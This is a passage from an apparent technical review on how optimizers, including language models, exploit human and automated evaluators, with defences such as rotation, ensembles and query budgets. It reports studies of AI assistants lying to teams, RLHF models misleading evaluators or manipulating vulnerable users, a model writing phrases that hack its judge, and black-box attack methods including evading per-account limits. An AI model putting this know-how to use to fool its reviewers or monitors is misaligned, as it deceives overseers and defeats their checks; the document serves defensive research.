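Each new person in the bandit game answered only 100 queries, but developing the optimizer took far more. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it with 18 combinations of settings, for up to 900,000 iterations each. To find the best version, they ran 2,000 simulated games for each combination after every 100,000 iterations. This comparison alone used 324,000 games, or 32.4 million simulated choices. The learner model was based on about 48,400 human choices.

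Dezfouli and colleagues used a small learner model, with between 3 and 10 units in its recurrent layer, depending on the game. A small model is less likely to make wild predictions about situations that never arose in normal play, and an optimizer may lead it into such situations. The learner model still had some error, since the optimizer drew it to the target on 76.4% of choices, compared with 70% for real people.

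The model also has to describe the right kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another optimizer against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. This optimizer achieved 73.4% against Q-learning but only 58.1% against the model of human players. The optimizer trained on the human model achieved 55.2% against Q-learning.

A hand-written rule did as well as the trained optimizer. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry in a competition that used the same game and 3,521 people. Their rule drew 262 of these people to the target on 69.8% of choices. It relied on the idea that people like regular patterns:

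- At first, every second choice of the target paid. Later it was every third, then every fourth and every fifth, before the rewards became more frequent again.
- Trying the other square interrupted the pattern, which resumed only when the person had gone back to the target.
- The other square held rewards mainly when the person seemed committed to the target, and any left over went into the final trials.

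The best schedule that ignored people's choices did about five points worse. Responding to each person's choices therefore seems to improve only modestly on a good fixed sequence, although the schedules also differed in other ways. It is less clear whether hand-written rules or fitted models work better in general. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that quantitative models shaped choices most successfully in its task.

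Favouring one square isn't an error in itself, because both hold 25 rewards. But the players were trying to collect as many rewards as they could, and the bias slightly reduced the number they found. Under the winning rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, and the others found 24.6.

### Explaining and detecting the steering

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of steering in a four-unit network, small enough to chart completely. For a given event, such as choosing a square and getting nothing, they calculated where the network's preference would settle if the event kept repeating. In the bandit game, the settling point for an unrewarded choice was a log-odds of −0.24 (a probability of 44%) under normal conditions and 1.11 (75%) under steering. In the go/no-go game, the settling point for the rare shape also changed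 sign, from −2.81 to 1.32.

On this account, steering changes both what people choose at the time and how they respond to later events. A person who keeps favouring an option after it has stopped giving rewards needs fewer rewards to keep choosing it, which fits the tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues observed.

About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had almost no preference at the start. George and colleagues also report that the starting point predicted how susceptible a person was, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means the change from the starting point, this may be weaker evidence than it looks, because a slope of −1 would appear even if everyone ended at the same place.

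To detect steering, George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's record of choices and flagging anyone whose settling point lies outside the normal range. The method requires a good estimate of that range and enough choices from each user to fit the network. Dezfouli and colleagues' bandit game lasted only 100 choices. An honest service in which one option really is better could presumably shift the settling point too.

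### Altered images

People also respond slightly to pictures designed to fool image classifiers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs so that a group of neural networks would classify them as a chosen wrong object. They then showed people two altered copies of one photograph, for example one that the networks classified as a cat and one as a truck, and asked which looked more like a cat. People could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and Mozer, who worked on the experiments, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

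When each colour value could change by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people picked the predicted copy 52% of the time. A neural network that had played no part in making the pictures picked it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change. Averaged over four sizes from 2 to 16 levels, people picked the predicted copy between 5 and 7 percentage points more often than chance. A change of 16 levels is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the usual limit for attacks on classifiers.

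In a different test, 38 people saw single pictures very briefly, with changes of up to 32 levels. They chose the wrong one of two labels 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same changes were upside down. With unlimited time, the error rates on pictures of cats and dogs were 13.5% and 8.9%. The larger changes may have worked partly by hiding informative details.

None of the two-picture tests produced an exploit in the sense used for classifiers, because neither answer contradicted what the photograph showed. When people had to label single pictures, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. The networks supplied all the feedback for the search, so the tests did not measure how far an optimizer could get by querying a person directly.

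Other evidence suggests that people and networks have less in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Superficial features such as colour had helped people guess the networks' labels. Veerabadran and colleagues' test guards against some of these effects, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks.

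Better surrogates produce larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks. Small image changes designed on these networks greatly disrupted how people categorized the images, whereas changes designed on ordinary networks had almost no effect. The successful changes were well above the size the networks were trained to resist, but still smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. Weak effects from ordinary networks therefore don't show that human vision is robust. With larger changes, though, it becomes harder to say whether the person is wrong or the picture really looks like something else.

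### Misleading explanations and advice

Many AI systems that advise people also show how much each piece of information contributed to the advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether someone could bias people's decisions by altering only these explanations. The tasks were to predict a person's income, predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and detect bias or toxic language in short texts.

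Li and Yin first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people and fitted a model of human decisions for each task. The models predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. Li and Yin then used these models to adjust the AI's explanations, with up to 100 steps per search and five searches per case. They aimed to induce prejudiced decisions, such as judging that men earn over $50,000 and women don't. Each altered explanation still had to support the AI's actual recommendation.

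Next, 310 new people made 15 decisions each with the altered explanations, while others saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. Li and Yin compared how much the rates of false positives and false negatives differed between groups such as men and women. With the altered explanations, the gap was significantly wider in false positives for income and reoffending, and in false negatives for bias in texts. The result for toxic language was only marginal. The effect was therefore clear in only some of the eight comparisons (four tasks with two measures each).

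People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. Each person saw only one kind, so they could not compare the two. When Li and Yin instead used the same method to help people make more accurate decisions, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

A longer interaction with feedback gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each player then divided points among the three players and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly.

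For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the next 15 rounds it could lie, and it used a model of the team's trust to decide when. To make a lie convincing, it repeated a wrong answer given by the player who had been most accurate so far.

For 13 teams, the assistant predicted trust with a neural network fitted to human data, and the teams' scores fell significantly below those of the first ten rounds. For the other 12, it used a simpler psychological formula, and the fall was not significant. Players gave fewer and fewer points to the answer chosen by the neural-network assistant, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the damage.

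No team played the last 15 rounds with an honest assistant or with one that lied at random, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by well-timed lies from the harm done by wrong answers in general. The two kinds of assistant that teams did use differed significantly, which suggests that the choice of when to lie made some difference.

### Training on human approval

When developers train a language model on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most of the queries go to a reward model fitted to people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how this training affects the people who later check the model's work. The evaluators in the study had a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems.

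After training, the model convinced the evaluators more often but was not correct more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. These are exploits because the evaluators approved work they were supposed to reject. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. But comparing error rates before and after training doesn't show how many queries the change took. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more of the errors.

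*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Real users may be harder for a model to tell apart than simulated ones.

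### When persuasion is an exploit

Conversation gives an optimizer many more options than two squares or a fixed set of answers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

More interactions don't necessarily mean more persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A chatbot that hides its purpose can't press its case as hard. The topic also may not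 have come up often, so the length of the contact is a poor guide to the number of relevant queries.

A change of opinion or a donation is an exploit only when it departs from what the person's own standard supports. Suppose someone opposes a policy because they expect it to raise prices. If a chatbot shows them sound evidence that it won't and they change their mind, they are applying their standard correctly. If the chatbot invents the evidence, the same change of mind is an exploit. A donation is also an exploit if a false claim leads someone who wants to help as many people as possible to give to an ineffective charity.

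An average shift of 21 points could consist of justified changes, unjustified ones or both. To count exploits, a study would have to find out what people conclude after checking the claims and hearing the other side.

### No success curve for a single person

These experiments report either an average effect across many people after a fixed number of trials or an error rate after training. None measures how the chance of success against one particular person changes with the number of attempts, and no such study appears to have been published. For example, a shift of 20 points in 100 choices between two squares doesn't show how many attempts it would take to get a given reviewer to approve a faulty report.

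In principle, a study could have one reviewer judge a long series of reports with known faults, while an optimizer revised and resubmitted each rejected report until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. Each report would count as one case, like an image in a test of an image classifier. But the reviewer's judgement would change during the series, so the experimenters would need several reviewers, each seeing the reports in a different order.

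An optimizer would need many queries to detect weak effects. If an altered picture shifts a person's choices from 50% to 52%, it takes about 2,400 independent choices for the shift to equal its 95% margin of error. At five seconds per choice, that is more than three hours for one picture. A shift to 70% would need only about 24 choices. An optimizer that can query only one person will therefore mostly miss weak effects, though it can follow up strong ones.

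### What makes people harder or easier to search

People remember earlier queries. The label-only searches on classifiers submit long series of nearly identical pictures, and a person would soon notice the repetition. An optimizer querying a person has to vary its attempts or spread them out, which makes it harder to learn from small differences between answers.

Suspicion also limits the number of useful attempts. In the psychological formula that Musaffar and colleagues used, trust in an adviser who has been right s times and wrong f times has an average value of

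(1 + w_s s) / (2 + w_s s + w_f f),

where w_s and w_f are the weights that a person gives to right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant has been right seven times and wrong three times, and needs to keep trust at one third or more. If both weights are 1, trust starts at 67%, and the assistant can give 12 wrong answers in a row. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, trust starts at 44%, and it can give only two. Right answers in between restore some trust but use up rounds. The formula itself did not predict the teams' behaviour very well, so these numbers only illustrate how much the weights matter.

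Tiredness makes people stop answering, which limits the number of queries, but it also makes them careless and so easier to exploit. In the go/no-go game, people made more mistakes on the rare shape as the session went on, and the optimizer placed more of the rare shapes towards the end.

Consulting others should help, but it wasn't enough for the trivia teams, who talked before every decision. Their conversations did contain useful clues. When Musaffar and colleagues had language models divide the points using each team's record, the models scored higher if they could also read the team's chat. A colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's answer might be a better check than teammates who have.

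People are easier to search mainly because they share so many biases. In the bandit game and the tests of explanations, the optimizer worked on people who had contributed nothing to its model. Veerabadran and colleagues also found pictures that swayed separate groups of participants. An optimizer can therefore spread its queries over thousands of people, none of whom sees enough to become suspicious, and use the result on someone new. The result won't work equally well on everyone, as the 36% who resisted steering show.

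## Transfer between evaluators and the effect of rotation

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their optimizer on a model of human players and then used it on new people. The same approach works against machines, where an optimizer can search mostly on a surrogate and use the target mainly to check the results. A defender can respond by replacing the target before anyone has queried it for long, but replacing it sometimes makes an exploit easier to find.

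### Few queries to the target

Suya and colleagues saved queries by searching the target only when an exploit from a surrogate had failed on it. If a share t of the exploits transfer and each failure leads to q more queries on average, the average number of target queries per case is

1 + (1 − t)q.

With t = 90% and q = 200, this is 21 queries. The cases that fail to transfer may be harder than most, so q can be higher than the average for a search on all cases.

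In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made exploits on two surrogates, the convolutional network VGG-16 and a transformer. They then trained an image generator called JAD on pairs of original and altered pictures and steered it towards the regions that both surrogates relied on most. Against ResNet-50, which had no part in the training, JAD succeeded on every test picture with an average of 3.29 queries and a median of 1. RayS, which starts without prior knowledge, averaged 244 queries and succeeded on 97.6% of the pictures. The budget was 1,000 queries per picture, and no pixel value could change by more than 0.063.

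The paper describes the final search in two incompatible ways. According to the text, JAD tests several candidates on the target at every step of generation, which would take far more than the three queries reported. In the pseudocode, the surrogates guide the search and the target only checks the results, which fits the reported count.

The comparison may also overstate JAD's advantage. ADBA succeeded on only 77% of pictures here, while Liu and colleagues measured 93.5% for it with the same number of queries and a stricter size limit. But JAD isn't the only method that benefits from prior knowledge. MCG-Attack, an older method that also uses a surrogate, averaged 32 queries on ResNet-50, again with a median of 1.

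The target's answers can also help the optimizer make better use of its surrogates. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes two methods of this kind. BASES attacks several surrogates at once and uses feedback from the target to adjust each one's weight, so with ten surrogates it has only ten numbers to tune. TREMBA learns compact codes for effective changes and searches only among them. *Back in Black* reports an average of 27 queries for TREMBA on ResNet-34, compared with 73 for the Square Attack on ResNet-50.

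A surrogate can help a lot in some cases and very little in others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used one to prepare the starting point for a label-only search on ResNet-50. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images took at most 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700.

These counts leave out the work done away from the target. If preparing the surrogates and generator takes C units of computation, and the local search for each case takes L, an attacker with K cases does C/K + L units of uncounted work per case. This can be large. Li and colleagues tried to train a rival generator, CDMA, on ImageNet. CDMA typically needs one query per picture on CIFAR-10, but each pass over ImageNet took 115 minutes on their graphics card, and after 100 passes, or about eight days, it still performed far worse than its published results on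 other datasets. A shortage of computing power might deter such an attacker, though a charge per query would have little effect.

### One change for many pictures

A *universal perturbation* is a single change that makes a classifier mislabel many different pictures. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, searched for one without submitting any picture twice. A defender who looks for long series of nearly identical pictures would therefore miss the search. It works as follows:

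1. Draw a set of candidate patterns. For ImageNet, each is a tile of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, repeated across the whole picture, so the optimizer has only 27 numbers to choose.
2. Add each candidate to its own batch of fresh pictures and use the classifier's scores to measure how much harm it does on average.
3. Rank the candidates and let CMA-ES, the optimizer from the monkey experiments, draw better ones. Return to step 2 until the pictures run out.

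A pattern built with one query on each of 40,000 pictures fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of new pictures and Inception v3 on 22%. A related method with two queries per picture reached 71% and 46%. The pattern's size was limited to 0.05, and any wrong label counted as a success.

Finding the universal perturbation took 40,000 queries, although applying it takes only one query per picture. With the same 40,000 queries, the Square Attack could have found exploits for about 550 pictures, at an average of 73 queries each. A universal perturbation is therefore worth searching for mainly when someone has many more pictures than that or must avoid repeated queries.

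Producing a chosen label took far more queries. The one-query method used 40 million to find a pattern that worked on 21% of pictures. Willmott and colleagues concede that this is impractical. They mention only about 14 million extra pictures for this test, so some pictures were apparently used more than once.

### Why exploits transfer

Evaluators with similar architectures tend to make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues' comparison includes MuMoDIG, a transfer method that develops exploits on a surrogate model without feedback from the target. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the exploits worked on an average of 93% of pictures against three other convolutional networks and 64% against three transformers. The gap was much smaller with a transformer as the surrogate, with success rates of 76% against convolutional networks and 81% against transformers.

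A shared training history has a similar effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, using the same human preference data. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary responses.

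The differences appeared under optimization. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, others built on the same pretrained model also tended to overrate the winner, while those built on different pretrained models gave it significantly lower scores. The seed changed both the text and the initial weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Evaluators can also share an error because they have all learned the same useful clue. In the human data for one summarization task, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the reward models learned to favour length. A language model trained against five of them together doubled the length of its summaries, making them far longer than any in that data.

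Transfer is weaker when the attack must produce a particular wrong label. In this setting, JAD succeeded on about 94% of pictures against convolutional networks but on only 47% to 57% against transformers.

### Rotation as a series of fresh chances

Suppose that a defender replaces the evaluator after every m queries. Let F(m) be the probability that an optimizer finds an exploit on a fresh evaluator within m queries. If nothing carries over and the outcomes are independent, all R evaluators hold out with probability (1 − F(m))^R. The optimizer's chance of at least one success is therefore

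1 − (1 − F(m))^R.

On Liu and colleagues' success curve for ResNet-50, F(50) = 55%. With 50 queries to each of three such evaluators, the attacker would have a 1 − 0.45³ = 91% chance of success. If the attacker instead used all 150 queries on one evaluator, the chance would be 69% to 73%, interpolating between the measured 66% after 100 queries and 92% after 500. Even if allowing for some error widens that range to between 66% and 75%, rotation would have helped the attacker.

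This result assumes independence, which is doubtful if the attacker has to use the same picture throughout, because some pictures are probably easy to exploit on all three evaluators. In the extreme case, the attack would succeed on the same 55% of pictures each time. The attacker's chance would stay at 55%, and rotation would protect the other pictures.

It also assumes that one success against any evaluator is enough. An attacker who had to succeed against all three would have a 17% chance (0.55³).

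An attacker with several pictures can get fresh chances without rotation. Giving each of three pictures 50 queries on a single evaluator also yields a 91% chance of success, if their difficulties are independent. Rotation adds danger only for an attacker who has one picture, or one piece of faulty work, and would otherwise be stuck with an evaluator that is hard to fool with it.

### When rotation helps

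Let U(N) = 1 − F(N) be the chance that an evaluator survives N queries. Rotation helps the defender if R evaluators with m queries each are more likely to survive than one with Rm queries:

U(m)^R > U(Rm).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −Rm reverses the inequality and gives

h(m) < h(Rm), where h(N) = −ln U(N)/N.

The quantity h(N) is the average rate of success per query over the first N queries, among searches that haven't yet succeeded. Blind guessing with a fixed chance of success has the same rate throughout, so rotation makes no difference. If a search needs many queries before it makes progress, its rate is low at first, and each rotation returns it to that slow start. If most successes come early, each rotation returns the attacker to the most productive part of the search.

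The table applies this to three attacks from the section on image classifiers. The last column uses the formula and so assumes independence.

| Attack | Total queries | One evaluator | Fresh evaluator every | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 100 | 66% | 50 queries | 80% |
| ADBA, ResNet-50 | 100 | 49.5% | 50 queries | 40% |
| ADBA, ResNet-50 | 500 | 87.5% | 50 queries | 92% |
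| GuidedRay, chosen label, CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 69.5% | 500 queries | 61% |

Rotating every 50 queries would have protected ResNet-50 somewhat against 100 queries of ADBA, but would have made it more vulnerable to the better attack that followed. A defender who sets the schedule by testing known attacks could therefore weaken the model against a faster attack that appears later. The protection against ADBA also disappears by 500 queries, because the pictures still unsolved on a single evaluator by then are mostly hard ones, and rotation gives the attack new chances to solve them.

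This effect can be large. Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack on ResNet-50 took a median of 11 queries and an average of 73 against a single evaluator. An attacker who got a fresh, independent evaluator every 11 queries would need an average of two evaluators and at most 22 queries.

Rotation is less useful when what the attacker learns about one evaluator carries over to the next. If the replacements are exact copies, the search continues, and R evaluators with m queries each protect the defender no better than one evaluator with Rm queries. If the replacements differ but the attacker's progress still helps, the attacker starts ahead and also gets new chances to succeed, which can be worse for the defender than no rotation. Rotation therefore helps when early queries rarely succeed and the new evaluator is different enough that the attacker has to start over.

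### Choosing an evaluator at random

The fastest form of rotation picks an evaluator at random for every query. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when this helps against an attacker who knows all the classifiers but submits only one altered picture. For two classifiers, let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which each has an exploit. Let D be the share on which both have exploits but no single altered picture fools both. Choosing between them at random beats the better classifier if and only if

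D > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best odds are then 50:50, and the attacker succeeds on a share (η₁ + η₂ − D)/2 of pictures. No choice of odds can bring this share below half the attacker's success rate against the weaker classifier, unless the success rate against the stronger classifier alone is already lower than that. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a large D is hard to achieve in practice because exploits transfer between classifiers.

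*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the same problem for pools of three to six known models, where an attacker may be able to build one input that misleads them all.

Choosing a classifier at random is much less useful if the attacker can try again. Suppose one altered picture can fool both classifiers on 30% of pictures, and on another 20% both can be fooled, but only by different alterations. On a further 10% only the first classifier can be fooled, and on another 10% only the second. Each classifier alone is then vulnerable on 60% of pictures. Choosing between them at random reduces the attacker's success rate to 50% for a single submission. But an attacker who keeps resubmitting will eventually reach a classifier that the altered picture fools, and so will succeed on 70% of pictures.

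*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The rotation formula applies with one query per evaluator, so a randomized classifier that labels an input correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. A version that used the same noise every time, so that resubmitting a picture could never change the answer, was more robust than the random version in every setting tested against an attacker who just repeated the same input.

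Randomness can still disrupt attacks that depend on small differences between answers. In another of Lucas and colleagues' tests, a defence that cleans pictures before classifying them got 67% right under attack with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh random noise. Alternating between three fixed patterns did as well as fresh noise. Both kinds of variation helped even though the attacker could calculate slopes from the network.

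### Replacing evaluators on a schedule

Replacing an evaluator on a schedule gives an attacker time to learn about each one but limits how long that knowledge is useful. It works best when the old evaluator's answers give no information about the new one, as when fresh test data replaces a test set whose labels an optimizer has partly learned. Classifiers for the same task are harder to make independent of each other.

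Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, built pools of ten classifiers and replaced the whole pool after 1,000 queries. They made the classifiers by copying one base model, slightly altering each copy's weights at random and retraining each copy on differently transformed pictures. They also trained some of the copies to resist exploits.

To test replacement, they found exploits by querying the first pool and then submitted them to the next four. About 87% of the exploits failed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 21% failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. The permitted change of 0.3 was several times the usual limit for photographs, which may have made transfer easier. The attacker in this test only replayed old exploits, and would probably have done better by using the failures as starting points for a new search.

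Replacement also takes time. If a new pool takes T seconds to build, each query takes s seconds and K pools are in reserve, a pool must serve more than T/(Ks) queries or the reserve can run out. If a pool takes an hour to build, a query takes a hundredth of a second and one pool is in reserve, each pool has to last for 360,000 queries. A busy service could therefore have difficulty replacing its evaluators before an attacker has made a few hundred queries.

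### Requiring several evaluators to agree

With rotation, an attacker needs to fool only one evaluator. A defender can instead show every input to several evaluators and accept it only if they all approve. If an input fools each of R evaluators independently with probability f, it fools all of them with probability f^R. With three evaluators and f = 20%, that probability is 0.8%. Shared errors can remove most of this benefit, because an input that exploits a shared error fools all the evaluators.

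Developers usually combine reward models by averaging their scores or taking the median. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used a larger reward model in place of human labellers, reached an optimistic conclusion about such ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues tested them on human preferences and found that they reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

In a summarization test, either a single reward model or an average of five picked the best of up to 64 responses, and a larger reward model compared the winner with an ordinary response. The larger model scored the winner higher on 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with five built on different pretrained models. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single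 reward models and least often with ensembles of differently pretrained ones.

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Judgments from a separate language model that was not trained on this data also favored the ensembles, but showed more exploitation under reinforcement learning.

Some exploits survived in every ensemble. About 8% of responses in the data for a helpful assistant contained lists, but roughly half did after training against an ensemble. A language model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. Averaging more scores can't correct an error that all the evaluators make, and penalizing disagreement doesn't help when they agree on the wrong answer.

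In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering yes to "Is the answer correct?" At first, the model served as its own judge, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

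Adding three other models as judges and averaging the four rewards made training smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. This is a strong negative result because averaging logarithms gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three judges give "yes" a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it 32%. The model must therefore have found phrases that worked on most of the judges.

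Giving the judge outside information worked better than adding more judges. When Rentschler and Roberts told the judge the true answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. Tasks without known answers would need another trusted source, such as a careful human check.

### Retraining between rounds

Developers can also retrain the evaluator on new judgements of what the optimizer has found. Training KataGo on known attacks left its core weakness in place, but reward models have improved over several rounds of retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in place of human judges. They trained a much smaller reward model on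 these choices and optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

The gap between the small reward model and the large one narrowed with each round. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds with every method. Human reviewers might do less well than the large reward model, since they get tired and apply their standards less consistently.

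The developers got much better results when they trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds than when they used only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. The old comparisons presumably stop earlier exploits from working again.

The developers also control the optimizer in this setting, so they can discard what it has learned. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the language model from its original version in every round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. When they carried over some or all of the previous round's training, the language model often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even with a better reward model.

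## Query budgets and monitoring of repeated interactions

Even with rotation or retraining, a defender still has to decide how many queries to answer before stepping in. The limit has to be low enough to stop searches from finishing but high enough not to obstruct people who need the answers for honest work.

### Reading a budget from a success curve

A defender who has measured the success curve S(N) can set a query budget by choosing the highest tolerable chance of exploitation, α, and finding the largest N with S(N) ≤ α. If every attempt succeeds with the same small probability p, the budget is about α/p. With p = 0.01% and α = 1%, it is 100 attempts.

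A query budget can also be set from measured success rates. On CIFAR-100, GuidedRay induced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 2.3% of images within 500 queries and 5.3% within 1,000, so a budget of about 950 queries would keep the success rate to 5%.

That budget holds only for GuidedRay. If a better method makes the same progress k times as fast, its success curve is S(kN), and the defender has to divide the budget by k. Label-only attacks on the CLIP model provide a rough estimate of k. ADBA, from 2025, needed 500 queries to succeed on about half of the pictures, while the method Liu and colleagues published a year later needed 100. To succeed on 39.5%, ADBA needed about 360 (by interpolation) and the newer method 50. The newer method was therefore about five times as fast at the 50% success rate and seven times as fast at 39.5%, and the difference may be larger at the low success rates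 where defenders set their budgets. A safety factor of ten seems a reasonable minimum for a budget that has to last a year, which would cut the 950 queries to 95.

The test used to produce the curve also needs enough cases. If a search fails on all 200 pictures in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a tolerance of 1% takes about 300 cases with no successes.

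The tolerated chance of approval applies to each faulty report, so it has to shrink as the number of reports grows. If each of 1,000 faulty reports had a 1% chance of approval, an optimizer would get about ten approved. Keeping the chance of any approval below 1% would require a tolerance of about 0.001% per report, and confirming that directly would take about 300,000 test reports.

Some evaluators are so easy to exploit that no useful query budget would protect them. The Square Attack needs a median of 11 queries to fool ResNet-50, so a limit of 11 would still let it succeed on half the images. A defender would need a better evaluator before a budget could help.

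### Counting together whatever learns together

Suppose a company lets each copy of an AI system submit work to an automated reviewer 100 times a day. If 1,000 copies cooperate, they have 100,000 queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an exploit, a single copy has a 0.01% chance of finding one that day, and the group has a 9.5% chance.

For blind guessing, only the total number of queries matters, so 1,000 copies that never communicate are as likely to find an exploit between them as 1,000 that share their results. Sharing adds an advantage when the search is adaptive. By the majority-vote formula for test sets, an account that makes 10 submissions to a two-label test set of 10,000 examples can expect a false gain of about 1 percentage point, while a hundred such accounts that share their scores can expect about 10 points.

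A single query budget should therefore cover all optimizers that share what they learn. Copies of an optimizer do this if they read the same notes, if they are trained on each other's results, or if one operator sees all their answers.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verdict on a defence can depend heavily on the assumed budget. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The provider has the same problem of counting queries here, although someone copying a model this way isn't looking for an exploit. The paper tests antidistillation sampling, a defence that shifts the teacher's choice of words towards ones that should harm a student's training. In the original test, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% while cutting the teacher's by 20%.

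That test let the attacker submit each problem only once. Libon and colleagues reused the 5,231 school mathematics problems but allowed more queries, so the attacker could resubmit problems the teacher had got wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the student almost fully recovered its accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings.

An attacker can enlarge the query budget by getting around rate limits, paying for a higher tier of access or spreading queries over several accounts, which per-account limits don't prevent. Libon and colleagues count the number of different problems separately, as the *data budget*, because writing good new problems takes much more effort than repeating queries. For a reviewer, the corresponding difference is between many attempts to get one report approved and one attempt with each of many reports.

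The attacker also gained a lot by deleting repetitive passages from the teacher's answers before training on them. This took no extra queries, and no provider can count or limit such work.

A query budget has to be large enough for honest users, who must retry because the defence spoils some of their answers too. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries an honest user would need to get correct answers, and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, where honest users have to retry most, this was enough for an almost complete recovery. A provider that degrades its answers may therefore have to raise its query limits, which removes part of the protection.

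### When a rejection costs more than an approval

A plain count treats all queries alike, but an upload that a content filter rejects may get the account suspended, while an accepted one costs almost nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of a search as

Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the classifier flags as bad. They counted both kinds for several label-only searches against ResNet-50. The last column below adds an assumption, that an account closes after ten flagged queries.

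| Search | Size of change measured by | All queries | Flagged | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean distance | 4,555 | 3,843 | 385 |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean distance | 1,752 | 953 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest single change | 3,591 | 1,789 | 179 |
| RayS | Largest single change | 328 | 244 | 25 |

In every search, at least half of the queries were flagged, so a penalty for rejections can be much more restrictive than a limit on the total number of queries.

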